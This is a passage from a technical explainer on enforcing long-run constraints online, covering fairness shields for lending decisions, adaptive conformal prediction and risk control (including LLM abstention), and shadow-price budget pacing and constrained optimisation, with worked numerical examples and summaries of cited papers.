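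The short-term bound is also weaker, because its exponent has the smaller group's share divided by 32 in place of 1/32, and it includes an extra term for the chance that too few people from one group have applied. If group B makes up 40% of applicants and both margins are 0.1, the exponential terms alone take 25,000 decisions to fall to 9%.

Cano and colleagues compared this version with two of the periodic enforcers on the income, reoffending and credit data. They used three training methods and two ways of forming the groups for each dataset, which makes 18 combinations. Each result covers 500 people:

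| Average over 18 combinations | Energy | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a third of the run | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Gap at the end | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Decisions changed | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The energy shield ended with the smallest gap, but the comparison was uneven. The periodic enforcers only had to keep the gap within 15 points, while the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points. The dynamic enforcer did what it was designed to do with about a quarter as many interventions as the energy shield. A fairer test would have given the dynamic enforcer a 7.5-point limit too. The paper reports average gaps, but not how often each enforcer broke its limit or how much it reduced accuracy.

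The energy shield had a smaller final gap than the static enforcer in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all used the German credit data with gender as the group. There, the shield changed at most about one decision per run and ended with gaps of 5 to 10 points. The classifiers' own gaps on this data were only 1 to 5 points, according to *Fairness Shields*, so the design procedure probably chose a very gentle curve. Such a curve does little to correct gaps that arise by chance, and 500 decisions are too few for these gaps to disappear.

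### When the acceptance rate is unknown or changes

The right height of the curve depends on p, which a lender may not know. The lender can estimate p from the software's proposals so far and adjust the curve after each decision. It has to use the original proposals rather than the final decisions, which include the enforcer's changes. The estimate approaches p as proposals accumulate, so the curve approaches the right one and the average still converges to the target. Cano and colleagues state this as a theorem, though the appendix doesn't include a proof. In their simulation with a 65% acceptance rate, the average converged slightly more slowly than when the enforcer was given the rate.

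If the rate keeps changing in unknown ways, an energy shield can't guarantee that the average converges to a chosen point, but it can keep the long-run average within fixed bounds. If the software refuses everyone, all acceptances come from flips, so the average falls until it reaches a value L where ζ(L) = L. If the software accepts everyone, the average rises until it reaches a value R where ζ(R) = 1 − R. These are the two worst cases, and Cano and colleagues state a theorem (again without a printed proof) that the long-run average stays between L and R however the software behaves.

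The shape of the curve determines how useful this is. Two of the curves in the paper have their pivot at 50%. For the gentler one, ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)², the bounds are 25% and 75%. For the steeper one, ζ(μ) = 1 − exp(−128(μ − 0.5)²), they are about 43% and 57%, within the tolerated range of 40% to 60%. A lender that expects its software to change can therefore choose a steep curve and still meet the wide target, though not the exact one. But a steeper curve also makes the enforcer react more strongly to chance fluctuations when the software is behaving well.

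Cano and colleagues also simulated software whose acceptance rate rose and fell in a regular wave around 65%, with the pivot set for a constant 65%. The energy shields helped the average meet both targets, but the test was mild because the changes cancelled out over each wave.

### Why convergence gives no certain date

When the average converges to 50%, every run (apart from a set with probability zero) has a time after which the average stays between 49% and 51%. This time differs from run to run, and no single time is late enough for all of them.

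Suppose the average for the lender whose software accepts 65% of applicants is exactly 50% after 10,000 decisions. If the next 205 applicants are all accepted, the average rises above 51%. Each has at least a 46% chance of acceptance under the curve used earlier, so such a streak is extremely unlikely but possible. After a million decisions, it would take a streak of more than 20,000, which is still possible. Cano and colleagues themselves point out that although each run is certain to have a safe date, no single date is guaranteed to be safe for every run.

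A lender can therefore promise a regulator a date only with a stated probability, such as 95% after 37,600 decisions for the wider range. The date is also partly a matter of judgement. Cano and colleagues suggest that a college might wait two years before assessing such an enforcer's effect on admissions. If the regulator requires certainty on a particular day, the lender needs an enforcer that can take full control of decisions before then. It could run an energy shield for most of the year and switch to a deadline enforcer near the end, provided that enough decisions remain to close the remaining gap.

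## How can an error rate be held at its target?

To guarantee the lender's error limit, an enforcer needs a third option besides accepting and refusing, one that never counts as an error, such as passing the application to a loan officer. Suppose the software estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and answers only when it is confident enough. For a month with 100 applicants, the results might be:

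| Confidence needed | Answered | Referred | Wrong | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 24 | 24% |
| 70% | 60 | 40 | 9 | 15% |
| 90% | 25 | 75 | 1 | 4% |

With a single threshold, reducing errors makes the software less useful. The last two columns show that "error rate" can mean two things. With the threshold at 70%, the software is wrong about 9% of all applicants but 15% of those it answers. Statisticians call the second figure the selective risk.

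When a question has many possible answers, a system can return a set of them, called a *prediction set*, instead of declining to answer. The set is correct if it contains the true answer. To build it, the system gives each answer a score that is high when the answer fits the model badly, then includes every answer whose score is at or below a threshold. If the software estimates that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, "repay" might score 0.2 and "default" 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 gives the set {repay}, and a threshold of 0.9 gives {repay, default}, which amounts to a referral. A threshold of 0.1 gives an empty set, which always counts as an error.

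*Conformal prediction* is the standard method for choosing the threshold. It uses a sample of cases with known answers to find the threshold at which the prediction sets would have contained the true answer in slightly more than, say, 90% of those cases. The set for a new case has at least a 90% chance of containing the true answer, provided the new case is exchangeable with the sample, meaning that every order of the cases was equally likely. A recession would break that condition for a lender.

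### Moving the threshold after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced this condition with feedback. Their method keeps a working error level aₜ and sets the threshold so that it would have covered a share 1 − aₜ of recent cases. Let eₜ be 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, α the target error rate and γ a fixed step. After each outcome,

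aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

With a 10% target and a step of 0.005, an error lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises the level by 0.0005, so nine correct sets reverse the effect of one error.

The proof that this works has two steps. The first shows that the working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so no error can occur and the level rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and the level falls. Each update moves the level by less than γ, so it can't go below 0 or above 1 by more than γ.

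The second step adds up the updates. If E is the number of errors in T decisions, then

a_(T+1) = a₁ + γ(Tα − E), and therefore E/T − α = (a₁ − a_(T+1))/(γT)

The numerator can't grow, but the denominator does, so the error rate approaches α. The finite-time bound is

|E/T − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ)/(γT)

If the level starts at 0.1, this is 0.905/(0.005 × T), or about 0.18 after 1,000 decisions and 0.018 after 10,000.

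Most of that margin allows for too few errors, which is harmless. The working level can fall by at most 0.105 from its start, so the number of errors can exceed 10% of decisions by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the system runs. After 1,000 decisions, the error rate is therefore at most 12.1%, and it could be zero if the sets were much too large. The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds even if an opponent picks each outcome to cause an error.

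Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a 90% coverage target. They examined 12 stocks and plotted four, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than independent coin tosses would, and it performed well on all 12 stocks. In a second test, they predicted votes in about 3,000 American counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. Coverage with a fixed level dropped whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method stayed near 90%.

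Coverage swung much more widely around the target when Gibbs and Candès scored volatility forecasts by absolute error instead of error relative to the forecast.

### Meeting the target with useless answers

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the standard one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

A system can meet an error target without being useful. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. If the target is 10%, a system can return every possible answer 90% of the time and no answer 10% of the time. Its error rate is then exactly 10%, but its answers are uninformative.

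Adaptive conformal inference can behave similarly. Bastani and colleagues ran it on 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5, so that each true answer fitted worse than any before it. It returned the full range on most rounds. Its intervals averaged 1.839 in width out of a possible 2, while intervals just wide enough to include each outcome would have averaged 0.5.

### Meeting the target at each threshold and in each group

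One solution is to require the target error rate separately at each threshold the system uses. A system that meets the target overall by returning everything for some decisions and nothing for the rest fails this test, because it never errs at the first threshold and always errs at the second. Bastani and colleagues call a guarantee *multivalid* if it also holds within each of several groups, which may overlap.

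The method divides the possible thresholds into ranges (40 in the experiments). For each combination of range and group, it records the number of cases and how far coverage is above or below target. When a case arrives, the method combines the records of all the groups the case belongs to. It then looks for two neighbouring ranges, one with too much coverage and one with too little, and picks at random between two thresholds just either side of the ranges' boundary. These thresholds are so close that they almost always give the same result. With the right odds, the expected effect on the combined deviation is therefore about zero, whatever the outcome. The method assumes that the true scores aren't concentrated at a single value.

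On the rising scores, this method's intervals had an average width of 0.526. In another test, Bastani and colleagues took 20 years of data for one stock and added noise that differed between 20 overlapping groups of trading days. The multivalid method came close to 90% coverage in every group. Adaptive conformal inference came close overall but fell well short in most of the smaller groups.

The stronger guarantee needs more data. The deviation for each combination shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases in that combination. With two groups and 40 ranges, the lender has 80 combinations. One hundred cases in a combination are enough for a margin of roughly 10 points. If the lender's 100 monthly applicants spread evenly, reaching that number in every combination would take almost seven years.

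Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, analyse a simpler method for groups alone. It keeps one number per group and sets the threshold to the sum of the numbers for a person's groups. It raises those numbers after an error and lowers them after a correct set. Adding up the updates gives a bound for each group, as before. In their experiments, coverage converged faster than with the method of Bastani and colleagues, but the guarantee no longer covers each threshold separately.

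### Comparing with the best fixed threshold

Another way to rule out useless answers is to penalise thresholds for being far from the true score. For a 90% coverage target, the *pinball loss* is 0.9 × d when the threshold is too low by d, and 0.1 × d when it is too high by d. A method has no regret if its average loss is no greater than that of the best fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight. Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A useless system that sets the threshold to 1 nine times out of ten and to 0 otherwise then has an average loss of 0.09, twice the 0.045 of a fixed threshold of 0.9, so a no-regret guarantee excludes it.

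But Ramalingam and colleagues show that a method can have no regret and still be wrong every time. In their example, the coverage target is 50%, the true scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Each threshold is 0.1 too low, so no set contains the true answer. The method still has no regret because the best fixed threshold is off by 0.25 on average, which gives it a higher loss.

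Swap regret is a stricter comparison that reveals this because it is computed separately for each threshold value. On the rounds with a threshold of 0.4, for instance, 0.5 would have been better. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, if the true scores are spread out enough, having no swap regret is equivalent to having the right coverage at every threshold.

### Smaller steps

With a fixed step, the threshold keeps moving even when the data are stable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, for independent data from an unchanging source, a fixed-step method will return sets with no coverage and sets with full coverage infinitely often, because rare runs of luck eventually push the threshold to each extreme.

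They therefore shrink the step over time. Their version updates the threshold q directly:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + ηₜ(eₜ − α)

For stable data, the threshold converges to the correct value if the steps ηₜ have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. For any data, stable or not, if scores lie between 0 and B and the steps never increase, the error rate after T decisions is within (B + η₁)/(η_T × T) of its target. With B = 1 and ηₜ = t^(−0.6), this bound is 0.13 after 1,000 decisions and 0.05 after 10,000. With a fixed step of 0.05, the bounds are much tighter, at 0.021 and 0.0021.

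Angelopoulos and colleagues compared fixed and decaying steps on electricity demand and on 45,000 images, with a 90% coverage target. Long-run coverage was almost the same, but the chance of covering the next case was much steadier with decaying steps. Over windows of 1,000 cases, the fixed step stayed closer to 90% because it made up for chance errors by returning overly large sets. Someone who audits only coverage over such windows would therefore prefer the fixed step, even though its chance of covering each case varies more.

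Small steps also make the threshold slow to adjust to a sudden change. After 10,000 decisions, an error raises the threshold by less than 0.004. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the step size to increase again when the data seem to have changed, but each reset loosens the bound.

### Forecasting the next error

The methods so far react only after errors have occurred. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, add a forecast. They borrow the design from PID controllers, which engineers use to hold quantities such as temperature steady, and combine three parts:

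- The proportional part moves the threshold after each outcome, as above.
- The integral part responds to the sum of all past deviations from the target.
- The derivative part is a second model that predicts the next score, using trends or seasons the original model missed.

In the general form, the next threshold is q̂ₜ₊₁ + rₜ(Sₜ), where q̂ₜ₊₁ is the forecast and Sₜ is the number of errors so far minus the target number. When Sₜ reaches a chosen limit, rₜ becomes large enough that the next set contains every answer, so Sₜ can exceed the limit by at most 1. The error rate then approaches its target even if the forecasts are poor, as long as the limit grows more slowly than the number of decisions and the forecasts and scores stay within bounds where rₜ can still make the set contain every answer.

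The main test used forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with an 80% coverage target. Over ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the official ensemble's intervals missed the true number eight times. The controller's intervals missed it only three times, because its second model used data from other states where the ensemble was making similar mistakes. The error in this period was predictable, but in the same paper, a generic forecasting model made some stock-market results less stable.

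The experiments also show that good coverage doesn't guarantee useful intervals. On Amazon's share price, adaptive conformal inference with a large step kept coverage very close to 90%, but often by returning infinitely wide intervals. Adjusting the score threshold directly gave similar coverage without infinitely wide intervals.

### Errors that are more or less serious

A prediction set either contains the true answer or misses it, but many errors are a matter of degree. For example, software that outlines a tumour in a scan may miss 5% of it or half of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. If R(λ) is the average loss on n labelled cases at caution level λ, and B is the largest possible loss, they choose the smallest λ for which

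n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term treats the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. The average loss over all n + 1 cases is therefore at most α, whatever the next case's actual loss. If the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss is also at most α.

With 1,000 labelled images and a 10% target, the average loss on those images can be at most 9.91%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 random splits. The software missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. The average met the target, but these figures imply that many splits exceeded 10%.

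Selective risk, the error rate among the cases the software answers, doesn't meet the condition on the loss because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If the software answers ten applicants and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10%. A stricter threshold might remove five correct answers and leave the wrong one, which raises the risk to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles such losses by requiring stability instead, which roughly means that adding one case to the sample barely affects the result.

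*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) applies the feedback rule to general losses. The caution level changes by γ(lₜ − r), where lₜ is the latest loss and r is the target. By the same sum as before, the average loss approaches r for any sequence of data, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The paper tests the method on a model that estimates distances from images of a road, with intervals that should contain the true distance for 80% of pixels. Average coverage over 2,000 images was 80.00%, but the intervals were 18 metres wide on average, which may be too imprecise for a driving decision.

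The same rule could guarantee that the lender stays within its limit of 25 wrong decisions in a month of 100 cases. Suppose the required confidence starts at 50%, the step is 0.1 and the target is 19%. Each wrong answer raises the required confidence by 8.1 points, and every other case lowers it by 1.9 points, though never below 50%. The software refers everyone when the required confidence is above 100%, so the required confidence can't pass 108.1%. The number of errors therefore can't exceed 19 + (1.081 − 0.5)/0.1, or 24.8. Referring everyone after the 25th error would also meet the limit, but all the referrals could then fall at the end of the month. Both methods require the lender to learn immediately whether each answer was wrong.

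### Language models

A language model can decline a question, pass it to a person, or remove doubtful claims from its answer. Removing claims again uses one threshold, applied to each claim's confidence score. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys such methods and notes that reliability varies between topics and that aggressive filtering makes answers less useful.

A model's error rate and its target together set a minimum on how often the system must decline to answer. Suppose a model is wrong on 24% of questions and its operator wants at most 10% errors among the answers it gives. Even if the system declined only questions it would get wrong, it would have to decline (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 16%, of all questions. With real confidence scores, it also declines some questions it would get right, so the actual share is higher. In the lender's example,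 lowering selective risk from 24% to 15% took 40 referrals, compared with a minimum of 11. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies bounds and impossibility results for structured outputs.

Researchers often test these methods on random splits of one dataset. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 50 random splits and an 80% coverage target to evaluate long answers from Mistral 7B. Random splitting makes the calibration and test questions alike, so these tests can't show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

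*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines one such change. It tests eight small language models on four datasets, varying temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Changing these settings after calibration altered the scores even though the questions came from the same source. Tests that kept the settings fixed substantially overstated reliability in use. An operator who switches to a quantized version of a model therefore needs to calibrate again.

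### When only some errors come to light

The methods differ in what they need to observe:

| Method | Information needed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | A labelled sample in advance | Expected loss on the next case, if cases are exchangeable |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The true answer after every case | Long-run error rate for any data |
| Decaying steps | Whether each set was correct | The same, plus a stable threshold for stable data |
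| PID control | The same, plus past scores for the forecast | Long-run error rate for any data |
| Multivalid prediction | Whether each set was correct, and the groups | Error rate in each group and threshold range, in expectation |
| Online risk control | The loss on every decision | Long-run average loss for any data |

A lender can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid. If it therefore updates the threshold only after loans, the recorded error rate covers only loans. Suppose it accepts 50 applicants, of whom 5 default, and refuses 50, of whom 20 would have repaid. The recorded rate is 10%, but the true rate across all 100 decisions is 25%. Counting every refusal as correct would be worse, because each one would then lower the required confidence.

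One remedy is to reveal the true answer for a random share of cases and give those cases more weight. If the system checks one case in ten, it can make each update ten times as large, which keeps the average update the same as if it checked every case. The guarantee then depends on chance. For a 10% error target, random checking adds a margin of roughly 2 percentage points after 10,000 decisions, at 95% confidence. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) presents a method for this kind of feedback, with guarantees on coverage and regret for arbitrary data.

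In other systems, the feedback depends on the answer given. A shop that recommends several products may learn which one a customer wanted only if that product was among them. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses this case. Unlike earlier methods for partial feedback, its method does not assume that the data are independent and come from an unchanging source.

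Chatbot users reveal even less, since a thumbs-down shows that an answer was bad but not what the right one was. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses such ratings to control selective risk. Its method assigns a probability to each of many rules for when to decline, draws one rule for each question, and updates the probabilities after the rating. If dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings, the ratings will overstate the error rate and the chatbot will decline too often.

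## How can a budget be made to last?

A hard cap, like the lender's monthly limit, guarantees that a system never exceeds its budget, but the system may use up the whole budget on the earliest cases.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests a day and its staff can review 100 of them. The system can estimate the value of each review, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the only rule is a cap of 100 reviews, the system sends the first 100 requests for review and leaves the other 900 unchecked, for a total value of about 50. Sending every tenth request spreads the reviews over the day, but the total is still about 50. If the system sends only requests whose review value is above 0.9, staff still review about 100, but the average value is 0.95 and the total is about 95.

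### Finding the threshold with a shadow price

To set this threshold in advance, the system would have to know how the values are distributed. A shadow price, a running charge on each review, lets it find the threshold as it goes. The system reviews a request only if its value exceeds the current price μₜ. After each request, it updates the price:

μₜ₊₁ = max(0, μₜ + η(bₜ − ρ))

Here bₜ is 1 if the system reviewed the request and 0 if not, ρ is the planned number of reviews per request (0.1), and η is the step size. With η = 0.05, each review raises the price by 0.045 and each unreviewed request lowers it by 0.005.

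At a price of 0.5, the system reviews half of all requests, so the price rises by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.02 per request on average. At 0.95, it reviews only 5%, so the price tends to fall. The price holds steady on average only at 0.9, where exactly 10% of requests are worth more than the price.

If the price starts at 0, the system reviews too many requests at first. Adding up the updates, as in the proofs for error rates, shows that raising the price from 0 to 0.9 takes 0.9/0.05 = 18 more reviews than planned. The budget then runs out after about 820 requests, and the total value is about 89. Starting the price at 0.5 leads to only 8 extra reviews and a total value of about 93.

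The same sum gives a guarantee for any sequence of requests. The system reviews nothing when the price is above 1, so the price can't exceed 1.045. The system can therefore get at most about 21 reviews (1.045/0.05) ahead of plan, so the hundredth review can't come before request 791.

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyse a general version called dual mirror descent. For each request, the system picks the action with the highest reward minus μ times its cost, provided it can afford that action. Each resource has its own price. If requests come independently from an unchanging distribution, the expected regret, here the shortfall from the best choices with hindsight, is at most

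C₁ + C₂ηT + C₃/η

where T is the number of requests and the C's are constants. The second term reflects the price's constant movement, and the third reflects the time it takes to reach the right level. With a step proportional to 1/√T, both grow in proportion to √T. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee slower growth, even if it knows the distribution.

The method also works under some kinds of change. If requests follow a cycle, such as a daily one, regret still grows in proportion to √T, though it is larger for longer cycles. If an opponent tampers with r requests, regret increases by at most an amount proportional to r.

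### Pacing an advertising budget

Advertising platforms use shadow prices to spread an advertiser's budget over a campaign, a practice they call pacing. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose showing an advertisement is worth v to the advertiser and the highest rival bid is d. With a shadow price of μ on each euro spent, winning is worthwhile if v − d is more than μd, that is, if d is less than v/(1 + μ). The advertiser can therefore bid v/(1 + μ) without knowing its rivals' bids. If v is 2 euros and μ is 0.6, it bids 1.25 euros.

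*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) also describes throttling, in which an advertiser enters only a random share of auctions. Like reviewing every tenth request, throttling makes the money last but doesn't direct it to the best opportunities.

A controller that reacts to every auction can make bids erratic, especially for small budgets. In *Feedback Control for Small Budget Campaigns in Advertising*, Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025) tested a controller with hysteresis, which makes it less responsive to small fluctuations. In real auctions at Snap, it reduced pacing error by 13% and the volatility of the control variable by 54% compared with the baseline.

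Pacing also needs to be backed by a hard limit, and even that can fail if the system detects spending late. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns with an average daily budget of $10 can cost the advertiser at most $20 in any day and $304 in any month. If a campaign receives $23 worth of clicks in a day, the advertiser pays $20 and Google covers the rest, so the limit caps the bill but not the amount of advertising delivered.

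When all advertisers use such controllers, each one's adjustments affect what the others pay. Suppose one advertiser bids 10 euros and its closest rival bids 2. The advertiser can halve its bid and still win and pay 2 euros, but if the rival raises its bid to 3, the advertiser pays 3. In *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) prove that the controllers settle at a unique equilibrium if each advertiser's spending responds more to its own adjustments than to all its rivals' adjustments combined. That condition holds if every type of advertising slot attracts enough comparable bidders. Their model assumes fixed spending targets and a stable market, and they warn that pacing may become unstable where one advertiser consistently wins by a large margin.

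### When the future can be anything

The guarantees on regret fail if requests can change arbitrarily. Suppose the first 500 requests in the review example are all worth 0.2, and the last 500 are either all worth 1 or all worthless. If the system makes k reviews in the first half, it loses 0.8k compared with the best choice when the later requests are valuable, and 0.2 × (100 − k) when they are worthless. Setting k = 20 minimizes the larger of these losses, and the system then loses 16 in either case. With ten times as many requests and reviews, the loss is 160, so regret grows in proportion to T.

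For such sequences, Balseiro and colleagues instead guarantee a share of the best possible total. When each action costs one unit, this share approaches ρ (a tenth in the review example) as T grows. No algorithm can guarantee more without further assumptions.

A forecast can help a budget last. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints*, note that platforms such as Meta and Google typically supply a spending plan, which divides the budget over time according to expected traffic. The paper's method replaces the constant ρ in the price update with the planned amount for each round. Regret then grows roughly as √T divided by the smallest amount planned for any round. If the plan leaves some rounds with almost nothing, a modified method still keeps regret to about T^(3/4). But regret is measured only against strategies that follow the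 same plan, so a bad plan can produce low regret and poor results.

*Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows strategies that deviate from the spending plan. Regret depends on D, the largest difference at any moment between a strategy's total spending so far and the planned total. In the paper's example, red and blue balls with different values alternate in a stream. The system can take half the balls, or fractions of them adding up to half, and the goal is to do almost as well as taking all the red balls or all the blue ones. The two strategies' running totals never differ by more than one ball, and the regret stays below a constant however long the stream is. If the colours alternate in blocks of D balls instead, regret is proportional to D.

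These results apply when the system sees values and costs before deciding. If it sees them only afterwards, regret is proportional to D + √T. Both bounds include a factor of √log F for F strategies. Braverman and colleagues prove that neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor. In the review example with two very different halves, one strategy uses all 100 reviews early and the other saves them all. By midday their totals differ by the whole budget, so these bounds don't help.

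### Bandits with knapsacks

A system may also have to learn how much of the budget each action uses and how much reward it brings. Researchers call this problem *bandits with knapsacks*, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and the problem of filling a bag of limited size. The system learns these amounts only for the action it tried, and it has to stop when the budget runs out.

Suppose a company has 2,000 euros to check 1,000 requests, each containing one error. An automated check costs 1 euro and catches the error 30% of the time, while a human check costs 4 euros and catches it 80% of the time. Using only automated checks catches 300 errors and leaves half the money unspent, while using only human checks catches 400 but spends all the money on the first 500 requests. Using human checks for a third of the requests and automated checks for the rest spends the whole budget and catches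 about 467 errors.

The system doesn't know these figures at first, so it has to spend part of its budget trying both kinds of check. It can score each kind by taking its estimated reward and subtracting its estimated cost multiplied by a shadow price. At a shadow price of 1/6 of an error per euro, the two kinds score the same, since 0.3 − 1/6 equals 0.8 − 4/6. The system favours automated checks if the price is higher and human checks if it is lower.

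Stradi and colleagues note that regret of order √T is achievable when probabilities don't change and the budget is proportional to T. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) states that if rewards and costs can change arbitrarily, the best achievable result is a constant fraction of what the best fixed mixture would earn.

### Overspending now and saving later

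Some budgets, called long-term constraints, allow temporary overspending as long as the average returns to its limit. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that even with this freedom, a system can't in general match the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight.

Their counterexample is a game with two choices. To put it in terms of a power budget, suppose a computer runs at full power or holds back in each round, without knowing whether the round will be busy:

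| | Quiet round | Busy round |
|---|---|---|
| Full power | Reward 1, 1 unit under budget | Reward 1, 1 unit over budget |
| Hold back | Reward 0, 1 unit under budget | Reward −1, 1 unit under budget |

The computer has to stay within budget on average in the long run. If at most half the rounds are busy, it can run at full power all the time and earn an average reward of 1. If every round is busy, it has to hold back half the time, and its average reward is 0.

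An opponent can exploit this by making rounds busy until the computer has run at full power in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. If that never happens, the computer stays over budget. If it does, the opponent makes rounds quiet until exactly half of all rounds have been busy, and can repeat this cycle forever. At the end of each cycle, full power throughout would have earned an average reward of 1. But the computer held back in at least a quarter of the rounds before the latest quiet spell, and that spell at most doubles the number of rounds. The computer has therefore held back in at least an eighth of all rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8.

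Mannor and colleagues also found the highest reward a system can guarantee under one constraint. In this game, it is 1 minus the share of busy rounds, which is only 1/2 when half of them are busy.

Later research therefore uses an easier comparison, the best fixed choice that meets the constraint in every round. Such a choice can't save money in quiet periods to spend in busy ones. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, give an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than √t and whose total violation grows at most slightly faster than that. Both bounds hold at every time t, and the algorithm doesn't need to know when the sequence will end. It adds a penalty for violations to the loss of each choice, and the penalty grows as violations accumulate. However, if the problem is scaled so that no round can add more than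 0.5 to the violation, the violation bound only becomes useful after about four million rounds. Until then, it is larger than 0.5t, the most that could accumulate under any algorithm.

*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) proves that for two-dimensional choices, violation can be kept within a bound proportional to T^(1/3) while regret is kept to √T. On the same scale, that bound is 200 after a million rounds. Researchers had widely believed that for choices with two or more dimensions, keeping regret to √T meant violation had to grow as fast as √T in the worst case. The paper's algorithm takes a step that reduces the latest cost, then moves to the nearest point that meets every constraint seen so far. Each violation means that a new constraint has cut away part of the allowed region. A large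 cut must noticeably reduce the region's area or its perimeter, and both are finite, so there can't be too many large violations.

These two papers count only overspending, so later savings don't cancel it. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) distinguishes this measure from a net total. If a system overspends by 10 euros one day and underspends by 10 euros the next, the net violation is 0, but the violation without cancellation is 10 euros. The net total is the right measure for a monthly budget, but not for a limit that applies every day.

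### On average, usually or always

Like the limits discussed earlier, a budget can apply to each run or to the average over all runs. A *constrained Markov decision process* usually limits the average. Such a model specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward and cost of each action. The aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit.

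With a limit of 100 euros, for example, a policy meets the constraint if it spends nothing in half of its runs and 200 euros in the other half.

A requirement to stay within 100 euros in at least 95% of runs would rule out this policy. But it would allow one that spends 50 euros in 95% of runs and 1,050 euros in the rest, because it limits how often the system overspends but not by how much. A limit on the average cost of the worst 5% of runs would restrict both how often the system overspends and by how much.

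The designer can keep every run within budget by adding the remaining budget to the state, as the fairness methods did with counts of past decisions. If zₜ is the remaining budget and cₜ the latest cost, then zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ. *Saute RL* (2022) uses this method in reinforcement learning and assigns an infinite penalty once the budget is spent. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that, when the budget is a number of damaging events, an optimal policy can be based on the current state and the remaining budget alone.

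An enforcer that only blocks actions exceeding the remaining budget can still allow one that leaves too little for later. Suppose a drone has 4 units of battery left and needs 3 to fly home. It has enough charge for a detour that uses 2, but then it can't get back. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore defines a set of safe actions for each combination of state and remaining budget. According to a result cited in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), an enforcer can restrict actions this way without reducing the best achievable reward, if it is known how much of the budget each action uses and how it changes the state.

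In the review example, calculations for the different kinds of budget give these approximate results:

| How the limit of 100 reviews applies | Rule | Average value | Days over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | Review values above 0.9 | 95 | 47% |
| On 95% of days | Review values above 0.914 | 82 | 5% |
| Every day | Review values above 0.9, stop at 100 | 91 | None |
| Every day | Adjust the threshold to the remaining budget | 94 | None |

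In the last row, the threshold is 1 minus the number of reviews left divided by the number of requests left. If 20 reviews remain for 100 requests, it falls to 0.8. This rule almost matches the first without ever exceeding the limit, while the 95% rule is wasteful because it leaves a margin every day, even when none is needed. The comparison favours the strict limits, since the system knows how values are distributed and can skip a review without penalty, whereas the drone has to keep a reserve.

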